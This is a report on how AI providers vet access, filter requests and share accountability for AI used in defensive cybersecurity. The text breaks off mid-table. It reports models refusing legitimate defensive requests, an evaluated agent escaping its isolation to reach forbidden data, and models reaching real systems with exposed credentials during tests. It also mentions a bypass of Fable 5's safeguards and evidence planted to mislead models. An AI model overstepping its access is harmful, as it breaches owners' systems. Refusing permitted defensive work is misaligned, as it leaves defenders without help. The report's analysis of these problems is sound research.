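# Safeguards, verification and accountability for AI used in defensive cybersecurity

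## What defensive security work AI now does, and what makes it sensitive

Defensive cybersecurity means protecting computer systems and their data from people who don't have permission to use them. AI models now do a good deal of this work. They read source code for flaws, write fixes, take malicious software apart and reconstruct how an intruder got in. Intruders could use all of these abilities too, so AI companies, their customers and governments have put controls on the work. They vet users, filter requests, confine the AI to particular systems, keep records, check results, decide when to make a flaw public and determine who is responsible for damage.

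In this report, the provider is the company that develops and serves the AI model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer is the organisation or person that uses the model for security work. An agent is a model that uses tools to run commands or change settings over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. A third party is anyone else whose systems, software or data the work involves.

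### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a bank uses a free software library, maintained by two volunteers, to open images that its clients upload. The library reads each image's size from the file without checking it. If the stated size is false, the library writes past the memory it has set aside. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use. Flaws of this type are among the oldest in computing. The bank is the customer, while the volunteers and every other organisation that relies on the library are third parties. Dealing with the flaw takes a sequence of tasks, called a defensive cyber workflow.

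The first task is to find the vulnerability. An agent can read the code or use fuzzing, which means running the code on invalid or random data and watching for crashes. The *Issue Brief* from Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI developers, describes models writing the test programs used for fuzzing. Finding vulnerabilities in large numbers is no longer the difficulty. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity since the previous month, using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. These findings are sensitive because they can expose other organisations' software. If a bank finds a flaw in a software library, for example, it knows of a hole in every other program built on that library while the owners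 of those programs do not.

Someone has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, usually by making a proof of concept. This is a minimal exploit, meaning code or steps that make use of the vulnerability. For the image library, it would be a file that crashes the program. Poor confirmation leaves third parties to do the checking. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, looked at 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanner had produced about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of them. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, so curl may be an unlucky sample, or the two sides may be counting different things. The proof of concept is also the first product of the workflow that an attacker could use. A crash does limited harm, but the file shows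 where the flaw is, and someone with more skill or a better model can work from it towards a file that takes over the server.

The next step is to judge a flaw's severity, which depends on facts outside the faulty line of code: whether strangers can reach it, what they would gain, and whether another defence already stops them. Models have been less reliable at this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried AI tools on its own systems and had an experienced engineer review the results. Many of the reported issues were less serious than the model had suggested or were impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already addressed elsewhere in the code, where the model had not checked. Sorting them took the institute's most experienced engineers, and although code analysis had looked easy to set up, it used more human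 time than any other approach the institute tried. To judge severity better, an agent needs to know how the bank has arranged its defences, and its output is then a ranked list of the bank's weakest points.

To patch the library, the agent adds a check that rejects false sizes and runs the library's tests. Before, it only needed to read code, but now it must be able to change it, and a bad change reaches everyone who installs the next version. An attentive reader can also learn from the repair where the old version is weak. Anthropic wrote in May that the limit on progress had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Patching has still sped up. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on this increase. Horne said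 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

The volunteers publish their fix, and the bank takes a week to install it. Meanwhile, the bank's security team wants to know whether anyone is trying to exploit the flaw. An agent can write detection rules, which pick out files or network traffic resembling the exploit, and can search old logs for earlier attempts. Those logs hold clients' names, addresses and account activity, so the agent is exposed to customer data at this stage if it hasn't been already.

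Attackers seem to have made little use of AI-found flaws so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them, though this count misses any attack that went unnoticed. Old flaws may be good enough for attackers. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

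### Malware, break-ins and permitted attacks

Security teams also use AI to analyze malware, usually without access to its source code. Decompilers and disassemblers convert the malicious program into more readable instructions, and the model explains what those instructions do. This work is sensitive because the analyst has to keep a working copy of the malware, and a clear explanation of how it hides from antivirus software can also help attackers hide it better.

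Forensics starts after a break-in. The Frontier Model Forum says a model can help compare timelines, system logs and memory dumps, which are copies of what a computer held in its working memory at one moment. A memory dump can contain passwords, encryption keys and pieces of documents people had open. Few tasks expose a model to so much private material at once. Some of the evidence also comes from the intruder, who may have planted text in it to mislead the model.

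Penetration testing goes further than other defensive work because the owner of a system authorises someone to attack it and report what worked. The permission has a scope, meaning the systems and actions the owner has allowed. Two tests by human teams from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) show what such work can expose. In one, the team found unsecured administrator credentials and gained full control of the organisation's Windows network. It then found that the organisation's systems trusted those of several outside partners, and used this to get into one partner's systems. In the other test, which CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes, the team got in through a web shell, a small program on a web server that accepts remote commands. Another company had left it there after an earlier security assessment, and a real attacker could also have used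 it.

AI agents now do parts of penetration testing. When AISI probed its own systems, an agent found a mistake in how the institute had isolated its environment, raised its own privileges and reached data it had no permission to see. These steps count as success in a penetration test, but they would have been an intrusion without the system owner's permission. The institute has since fixed the mistake.

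### The same request from a maintainer and an attacker

A technique or tool is dual-use if it serves both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". One of the image library's volunteers might type this before a release. An attacker who wants to break into the bank might download the library, which is free to anyone, and type the same request. The word "my" doesn't show which of them is asking, since the attacker can write it too. In both cases the model receives the same code and the same question, and the right answer is the same description of the false-size flaw.

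A request for a proof of concept is also ambiguous. The volunteer wants one as evidence for a bug report, while the attacker wants one because it is much of an exploit. Their next requests tend to differ, with the volunteer asking for a patch and the attacker for an exploit that is reliable and hard to detect. Some requests are clearly harmful from the start, such as those for help stealing credentials, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse them. Most ordinary security work involves requests that are harder to judge.

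OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse therefore depends on intent and permission rather than technique. According to OpenAI's help page for its security products, a dual-use activity becomes abuse if the person means harm, has no permission, or goes beyond the permission given. A request may not include these facts, and if it does, the user may be lying, so the provider has to learn them another way or guess. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) concludes that the company cannot rely on one kind of protection alone, whether restricting knowledge or vetting users.

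A finished tool, like a request, can serve defence or attack. The attacks that the NCSC described in November involved agent software designed for red teaming, which means authorised exercises in which testers play the attacker.

### How much a current model can do

How much this matters depends on what a model can achieve for the person asking. AISI measures that with cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's earlier ranges, which involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

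Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a result from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but the model had no account on it. Its only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, without human help.

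Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models went beyond known tools by forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments and building their own software, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

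Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, notes that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the others. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. AISI had switched off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

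The missing defenders are probably the largest of these gaps, since 15 hours gives an alert analyst time to notice something, and we cannot tell from the test how often one would. The router mistake weakens the result as evidence about getting in from outside. It explains much less of the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range. Some conditions also held the models back, and AISI pointed out that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

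AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating only to models that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Real products have been harder to attack than the range was. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, Elite.

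A $168 penetration test would be a bargain for the bank, but an attacker who obtained the same model without its safeguards would pay no more. The evidence that AI helps keep intruders out is weaker than the evidence that it can break in. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

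### Trust, verification, safeguards and accountability

OpenAI's post *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) gives the company's goal as building the "trust, verification, and accountability" that would let many defenders have these tools. It also ties access to safeguards. These four terms often appear together, but they concern separate questions, and an arrangement can do well on one and badly on another.

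Trust concerns who may be relied on, and for what. The provider relies on the bank to use a less restricted model only to protect itself. The bank relies on the provider to keep its code and logs private. The two volunteers, who may not know about any of this, rely on both the bank and the provider to keep the flaw secret until a fix exists.

Verification means checking that such reliance is deserved. A provider can check that the bank is real, and perhaps that it has permission to test a given system. Outsiders can check a provider's claims if it gives them enough information. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had not done so, and that it had withheld details and in effect said "trust us". Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold some of them, because the details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. Still, by VulnCheck's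 count in November, only 19.4% of the findings that Anthropic had reported were public, and outsiders could not examine the rest.

Safeguards limit the harm when trust is misplaced or an honest person makes a mistake. They include filters on requests, limits on what an agent can reach, and a person's approval before a patch goes live. Vetting users does little to stop an agent from acting outside its task, and a well-known developer is no guarantee against it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

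Accountability determines who must explain, repair or pay for harm after it happens. OpenAI's help page makes the customer responsible for staying within the approved scope, but the volunteers and the bank's clients are not party to that agreement between provider and customer. If the proof of concept leaks before the fix is released, their chance of holding anyone to account depends on their legal rights and on whether somebody kept a record of what the agent did.

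## Deciding who gets access

A maintainer and an attacker can type the same request, so providers try to find out who people are before answering them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer trusted access, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions or more capable models than the public gets. The providers mostly collect evidence about who an applicant is, which is easier to check than what the applicant will do.

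OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. It is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers work that looks more like an attack, such as penetration testing and developing exploits.

### From application to removal

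Suppose the bank wants Daybreak for its security team. Any employee can start the application, but OpenAI requires an administrator of the company's account to approve and submit it. This confirms that someone who controls the account wants access, but the administrator may be a junior engineer acting without the agreement of the bank's management.

One of the image library's volunteers would apply as an individual, which requires being at least 18 and passing an identity check. Users on OpenAI's forum, in threads such as *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, describe being checked by Persona, an outside identity verification company. Such services normally compare an official document with a live picture of the applicant's face. Passing makes it likely that the account belongs to a real, traceable person, which deters people who fear prosecution and makes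 it harder for banned users to return. It does not establish intent, since a criminal can hold a genuine passport. A state intelligence service can also issue a genuine passport to an invented person.

For organisations, the providers look at more than identity. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and the defensive work it plans. According to *Fairwind Program*, Google DeepMind's web page for its trusted-access programme, Google goes further and runs background checks on an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. That record is probably the best evidence of intent that any of these checks produces, but a good record doesn't rule out a dishonest employee. Google leaves that problem largely to the customer, who may give access only to internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams and must track how employees use it.

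Applicants also describe what they want the model for, and OpenAI asks for legal attestations, which are signed promises about use. OpenAI can't test either on the day of the application, but both become useful later. If a bank applied to examine its own code and then starts probing a hospital's network, OpenAI can investigate because the activity doesn't match the stated purpose, and act on the basis of the signed promise. Permission to test a system is harder to establish through an application form, because OpenAI approves the customer once, while a penetration tester's permission changes with every contract. The company states that its approval does not itself authorise anyone to test anything.

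OpenAI then decides on the tier, weighing identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. The last criterion measures usefulness rather than trustworthiness, so a firm whose products protect millions of people does well on it, though its staff may be no more honest than those of a local school. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees a place.

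Vetting the right person achieves little if somebody else can log in as them. Providers therefore ask for phishing-resistant login, which uses a passkey or physical security key that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can reuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced in May that individuals using the most permissive models would need it from 1 June. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on, one company login for many services, resisted phishing. Mitchell's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked individual members for a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September and said that anyone without one would return to ordinary access. OpenAI also applies this rule to individual Blue users in Business and Team workspaces,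 which are paid shared workspaces used by small teams.

A hardware key shows that the person logging in has the key, but its owner could have lent it to them. The key protects only the login, and it doesn't protect against malware on the user's computer. Software that calls a model directly uses an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. OpenAI reduces this risk for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised security model, by accepting requests only from approved internet addresses.

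Approval alone does not change how a model responds. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a customer's administrator then turns on access for particular users or projects. Members whose software has a Daybreak switch must also turn it on before making a request. If an attacker takes over the account of a marketing employee who has not been given access, that account should therefore still face the ordinary safeguards. This arrangement relies on administrators to choose the right users and projects, and OpenAI has little way of knowing whether they have.

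Review continues after admission. OpenAI's April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, lists steps the company could take if risk rose: block more requests, cut quotas, make users log in again, move them to a lower tier, or remove them where it detected abuse. The provider judges people on what they do with the model only at this stage, after they have already used it, and a careful attacker may have done nothing that stands out.

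### How OpenAI's tiers developed

OpenAI piloted the programme in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose new safeguards were getting in the way of ordinary security work. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI's goal at first, according to its developer guide *Cyber Safety*, was for "very few users" to have to join, because it expected to calibrate its filters for everyone else. Researchers who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only scheme.

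By 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had announced an expansion of the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with further tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Members of the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure, and in August it split the programme into Blue and Red and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red members.

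The early security models differed from the ordinary ones mainly in that they refused fewer requests, and OpenAI said in May that it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes training GPT-5.6-Cyber to do better at some specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and linking exploits together, although the ordinary model still scored higher on some tests. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November for a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity and account requirements. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026), it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Being outside the top tier in May mostly meant losing convenience, but it now also means lacking the better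 tool.

These were OpenAI's rules at the end of November 2026:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
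| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Customers without Red approval can use GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that succeeded in every run on AISI's hardest range, with its standard safeguards on. Red approval reduces how often the model refuses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same split when OpenAI was preparing the first Astra model and planned to give its most advanced security features to a small group of testers. Blue approval appears to be losing value, since the table shows that it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. A Blue member without Red therefore has to choose between a newer model and one that refuses less often.

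### Access through security vendors

An ordinary Daybreak customer may use the models only for internal work and may not resell access or build it into a product. Security vendors needed an exception, and in June OpenAI launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Its purpose is to let vetted security companies use the models to protect their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build the models into their products.

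This route can reach the many organisations that will never run a security model themselves but already buy a firewall or a monitoring service. The drawback is a longer chain of trust, because OpenAI vets the vendor, but someone must then establish that the vendor's client owns the systems being tested. OpenAI warned in April that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose when people reach its models through another company's platform, and that it might limit such access, particularly where it keeps no record of use. It has since accepted some reduced visibility by making both a Blue and a Red model available on Amazon Bedrock, which gives Amazon's cloud customers access to models from several companies.

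### Anthropic, Google and the US government

Anthropic at first chose who got access. In April it selected partners for Project Glasswing, about fifty by May, so that they could secure important software before models like Mythos Preview spread. It also has a verification programme for security users. Its current arrangement looks more like OpenAI's. In November it announced two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong security safeguards and is open to the public, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

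Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, put the number of partners at more than 650 worldwide. Google gives priority to governments, national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and the companies behind widely used software. At launch, partners got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, for use with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Partners must use phishing-resistant login and may not share or sell access. They may do dual-use work, such as reverse engineering and authorised threat simulation, for defence or academic research. Applications go through the team that manages the applicant's Google Cloud account, so an organisation that uses another cloud company must first become a Google customer.

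These figures measure different things. Google counts partner organisations, each of which may have many users. OpenAI's thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams refer to an expansion planned in April, and Anthropic's fifty were the members of a project that had run for about a month. The figures still show roughly how widely each company meant to give access.

For some weeks in June, the US government also decided who got access. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reported that two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's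 request, it would provide GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

The critics included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he is right, the directive deprived defenders of a tool but did little to hinder attackers. Nationality was also a crude test because, although easy to verify, it is weak evidence of intent, and many of the people who maintain the world's software are not American.

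### A small circle or open criteria

The best argument for limiting access to a small group is that vetting is weak. If no check can establish intent, every extra member adds some chance of admitting an attacker, and one such mistake could do great harm when the model can break into well-defended networks. A provider can also know fifty partners personally, but not thousands. A small group may also provide most of the benefit of early access, because a few dozen companies maintain the browsers, operating systems and cloud services that nearly everyone uses, and their fixes reach people outside the programme. Google makes a similar case for Fairwind, which it says gives trusted defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers have the same abilities.

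OpenAI made the opposing case in its April plan, arguing that attackers won't wait and can already do harm with weaker models. It said that any lead defenders have is temporary, because advanced capabilities spread quickly between companies, and that the sensible response is to equip as many defenders as possible while the lead lasts. OpenAI also objected to a company choosing who may defend themselves. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria, such as proof of identity, that it could increasingly apply automatically.

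Some evidence suggests that the lead is short. About a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 performed nearly as well in tests of finding and exploiting flaws. This weakens the case for waiting, but less than it might seem, because GPT-5.5 came from another large American company with its own safeguards. The comparison doesn't show how soon an attacker could use an equally capable model without safeguards.

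Broad access also lets organizations address problems that a small group can't. The maker of an operating system can fix it for everyone, but only a bank can check the payment software that its own staff wrote. Limiting access to a small group also does not guarantee security, as the breach of access to Mythos in April showed.

In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than their arguments suggest. On the day Matin objected to picking winners, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) treated the move as matching Anthropic's restriction a week earlier. OpenAI has since released each new security model to a small group first. Its criteria aren't wholly objective either, because somebody has to judge how much an applicant would strengthen the security ecosystem.

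The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol was available only to customers with government approval. By August it was the main model in Daybreak Blue, and it is now available without any approval, with standard safeguards. Limiting access to a small group seems easiest to justify in the first weeks of a much stronger model, when a few large software makers can fix the most for other people. The longer the limit lasts, the more likely attackers are to have something comparable, and the harder it is to justify keeping honest defenders out.

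### Defenders who fit the rules badly

Small organisations can rarely use these models well on their own. OpenAI's plan recognises that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run them, and proposes reaching these organisations through security vendors, industry bodies, CISA-supported programmes and managed security providers. Fairwind assumes that a member has an internal security team, which rules out a firm with a one-person IT department. However, any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with public models. Google's charitable arm has also spent $36 million on 35 clinics that give free hands-on security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities in the United States. This help may be more useful to them than access to a model, because a list of flaws does little good without someone to fix them.

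Independent researchers have the strongest complaint. They can apply for Blue, but OpenAI takes Red applications only from business and enterprise organisations, though a few individuals have access as exceptions. Fairwind and Mythos 5.2 are also for organisations. A researcher with twenty years of careful bug reports therefore cannot apply for tools that an undistinguished consultancy can, even though the researcher's public record may be better evidence of good intent than the consultancy's registration. The practical reason for the rule is that an organisation has administrators, contracts and assets, which make it easier for a provider to hold it accountable if something goes wrong. It would be fairer to let individuals show accountability in other ways, such as by having a university or an established bug-reporting programme vouch for them.

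Individuals also put up with more in other ways. George Liu, a blogger, writes in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* that he joined because OpenAI's models kept blocking security work, and then had to set up a hardware key to stay. In the autumn, OpenAI told members that it would use Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that they would be training a competitor. Matin later told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

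Open-source maintainers do better, at least in principle. The image library's two volunteers can prove who they are, and they obviously have permission to examine their own code. By April OpenAI had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and selected maintainers of critical projects could get its tool for finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI also offers subsidised access, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee that applicants will be eligible or receive funding. A small library can be critical without anyone having noticed, so its maintainers may not be selected. Until someone notices, the volunteers may benefit from these programmes mainly through bug reports from better-equipped companies.

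Access for people outside the United States and Europe depends largely on politics. OpenAI plans to extend access over time to "trusted democratic allies and partners". That phrase could cover Japan or Brazil, but it offers little to a hospital in a country that the US government distrusts, even if the hospital runs the same software as one in Ohio. The June directive went further and excluded all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. Identity checks may be another obstacle, since an automated system can reject an honest applicant whose identity document and account are in different scripts. Defenders in excluded countries still benefit when someone fixes software they also use, but they get no help with their own networks, and the attackers they face are unlikely to observe the same restrictions.

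### The August removals

In August 2026, reports circulated that OpenAI had taken trusted access away from security researchers. The story came from the technology news site TechCrunch. Five researchers had told the site that they had lost access, which OpenAI attributed to a technical error. *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary by the news aggregator SentiSense, lists the removals alongside a pause in some of OpenAI's training, as if both were responses to the same danger.

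OpenAI gave the same reason on its help pages, writing that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It called this its own error and apologised. People who received an email about it could reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

This wording could mean either that the fault removed members who had passed every check, or that it let in people who had not properly passed and OpenAI then removed them. The second reading fits the text somewhat better, since OpenAI described removing access as part of fixing the problem and asked people to qualify again. It would also be more worrying for safety, because some accounts would have faced fewer refusals without adequate vetting.

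In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reported losing access after more than a month. Support confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss and advised the user to apply again. The user reapplied and was refused. In a second thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, the same user quoted the start of the message, which said that OpenAI could not verify the user's identity or that there was a problem with the account. There is no evidence that this user was one of the five who spoke to TechCrunch.

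In August, OpenAI's rules did not allow users to retry or appeal a failed verification, and its support staff could not overturn or explain the result. One user who had completed the Persona check and still failed asked only for confirmation that OpenAI's system had recorded the result correctly.

OpenAI has a reason not to explain refusals in detail, since a forger could use the explanation to improve the next attempt. But staff can re-examine a case without revealing why it failed, and the company had just acknowledged that the process made mistakes. Members can already get a similar review when a filter blocks a clearly defensive request. They can send support the error message and a description of the task, and OpenAI will investigate.

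## Deciding which requests to answer

The decision to block a request is automatic and takes moments. Support staff look at the request only afterwards, and only if the user complains. Vetting affects how strict the filters are, but approved users still face them, and most users have never applied to be vetted.

Automatic decisions can go wrong by letting an attacker's request through or by producing a false refusal, in which the model or its filters block a legitimate request. A provider can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Reducing both is harder because it requires filters that are better at telling attackers from defenders.

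### The path of a request

Suppose one of the image library's volunteers, using an ordinary account, asks for a file that triggers the false-size flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards that apply to such a request on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that score requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. A classifier can block the volunteer's request before the model writes anything, or block a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. Anthropic also analyses past use for patterns of misuse, which may identify an attacker but can't undo an answer the model has already given.

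A separate classifier is easier to change than the model's training. When Anthropic learned in June of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it trained an improved classifier in about two weeks without changing the model.

When a request is flagged, the provider may block it and show a notice, which in OpenAI's case suggests rephrasing or applying for trusted access. Alternatively, the model may give a safer partial answer, such as a script that checks whether a program uses the vulnerable version of the library. The bank would find that script useful, but the volunteer already knows which version is vulnerable and needs the crash file to test the repair.

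Anthropic mostly uses a third response, passing the request to a weaker model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. This gives the user a reply without giving an attacker the strongest model's help.

Cyber filters can also affect people who do no security work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work, and paddo attributes the gap to filters triggering on tasks unrelated to security. The weaker fallback model may also be easier to attack. By paddo's reading of Anthropic's technical documentation, every successful attack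 in the company's tests happened while the fallback model was running.

### Topic, stated intent and technical content

Each of these layers needs a rule about what to flag. The simplest rule refuses requests by topic, such as anything about exploits or malware. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of this rule with two nearly identical questions about how to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard schemes for classifying attacks put both questions in the same categories, so a rule based on topic has to treat them alike. But Windows administrators do this regularly and antivirus software would probably catch an abuse of it, while few people have a legitimate reason to do it on the Cisco device, where detection is weaker.

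Such rules also burden defenders most, because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending live systems in an American college competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused, deflected or gave watered-down answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off unnecessary ways into a computer. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them.

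The models in that study date from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current models, but its finding about why models refuse requests may still hold. Attack vocabulary and claims of permission predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. The models had apparently learned something subtler than a list of forbidden words, but they were still reacting to how much a request resembled an attack.

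Asking users to explain their requests is an unreliable remedy because attackers can lie and models have handled such explanations badly. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another for identical actions, purely because the opening lines differed. In the student competition, honest explanations seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

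The alternative is to ignore what users say about themselves and judge a request by what the answer would let someone do. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security firm Irregular, worked with security practitioners to find the properties that matter for this judgment. They wrote sample requests, rated them, and looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. When they found such a pair, they refined the ratings, and they ended with five dimensions.

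| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none | Full or nearly full automation |
| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user means to attack | Negligible | Critical to catastrophic |
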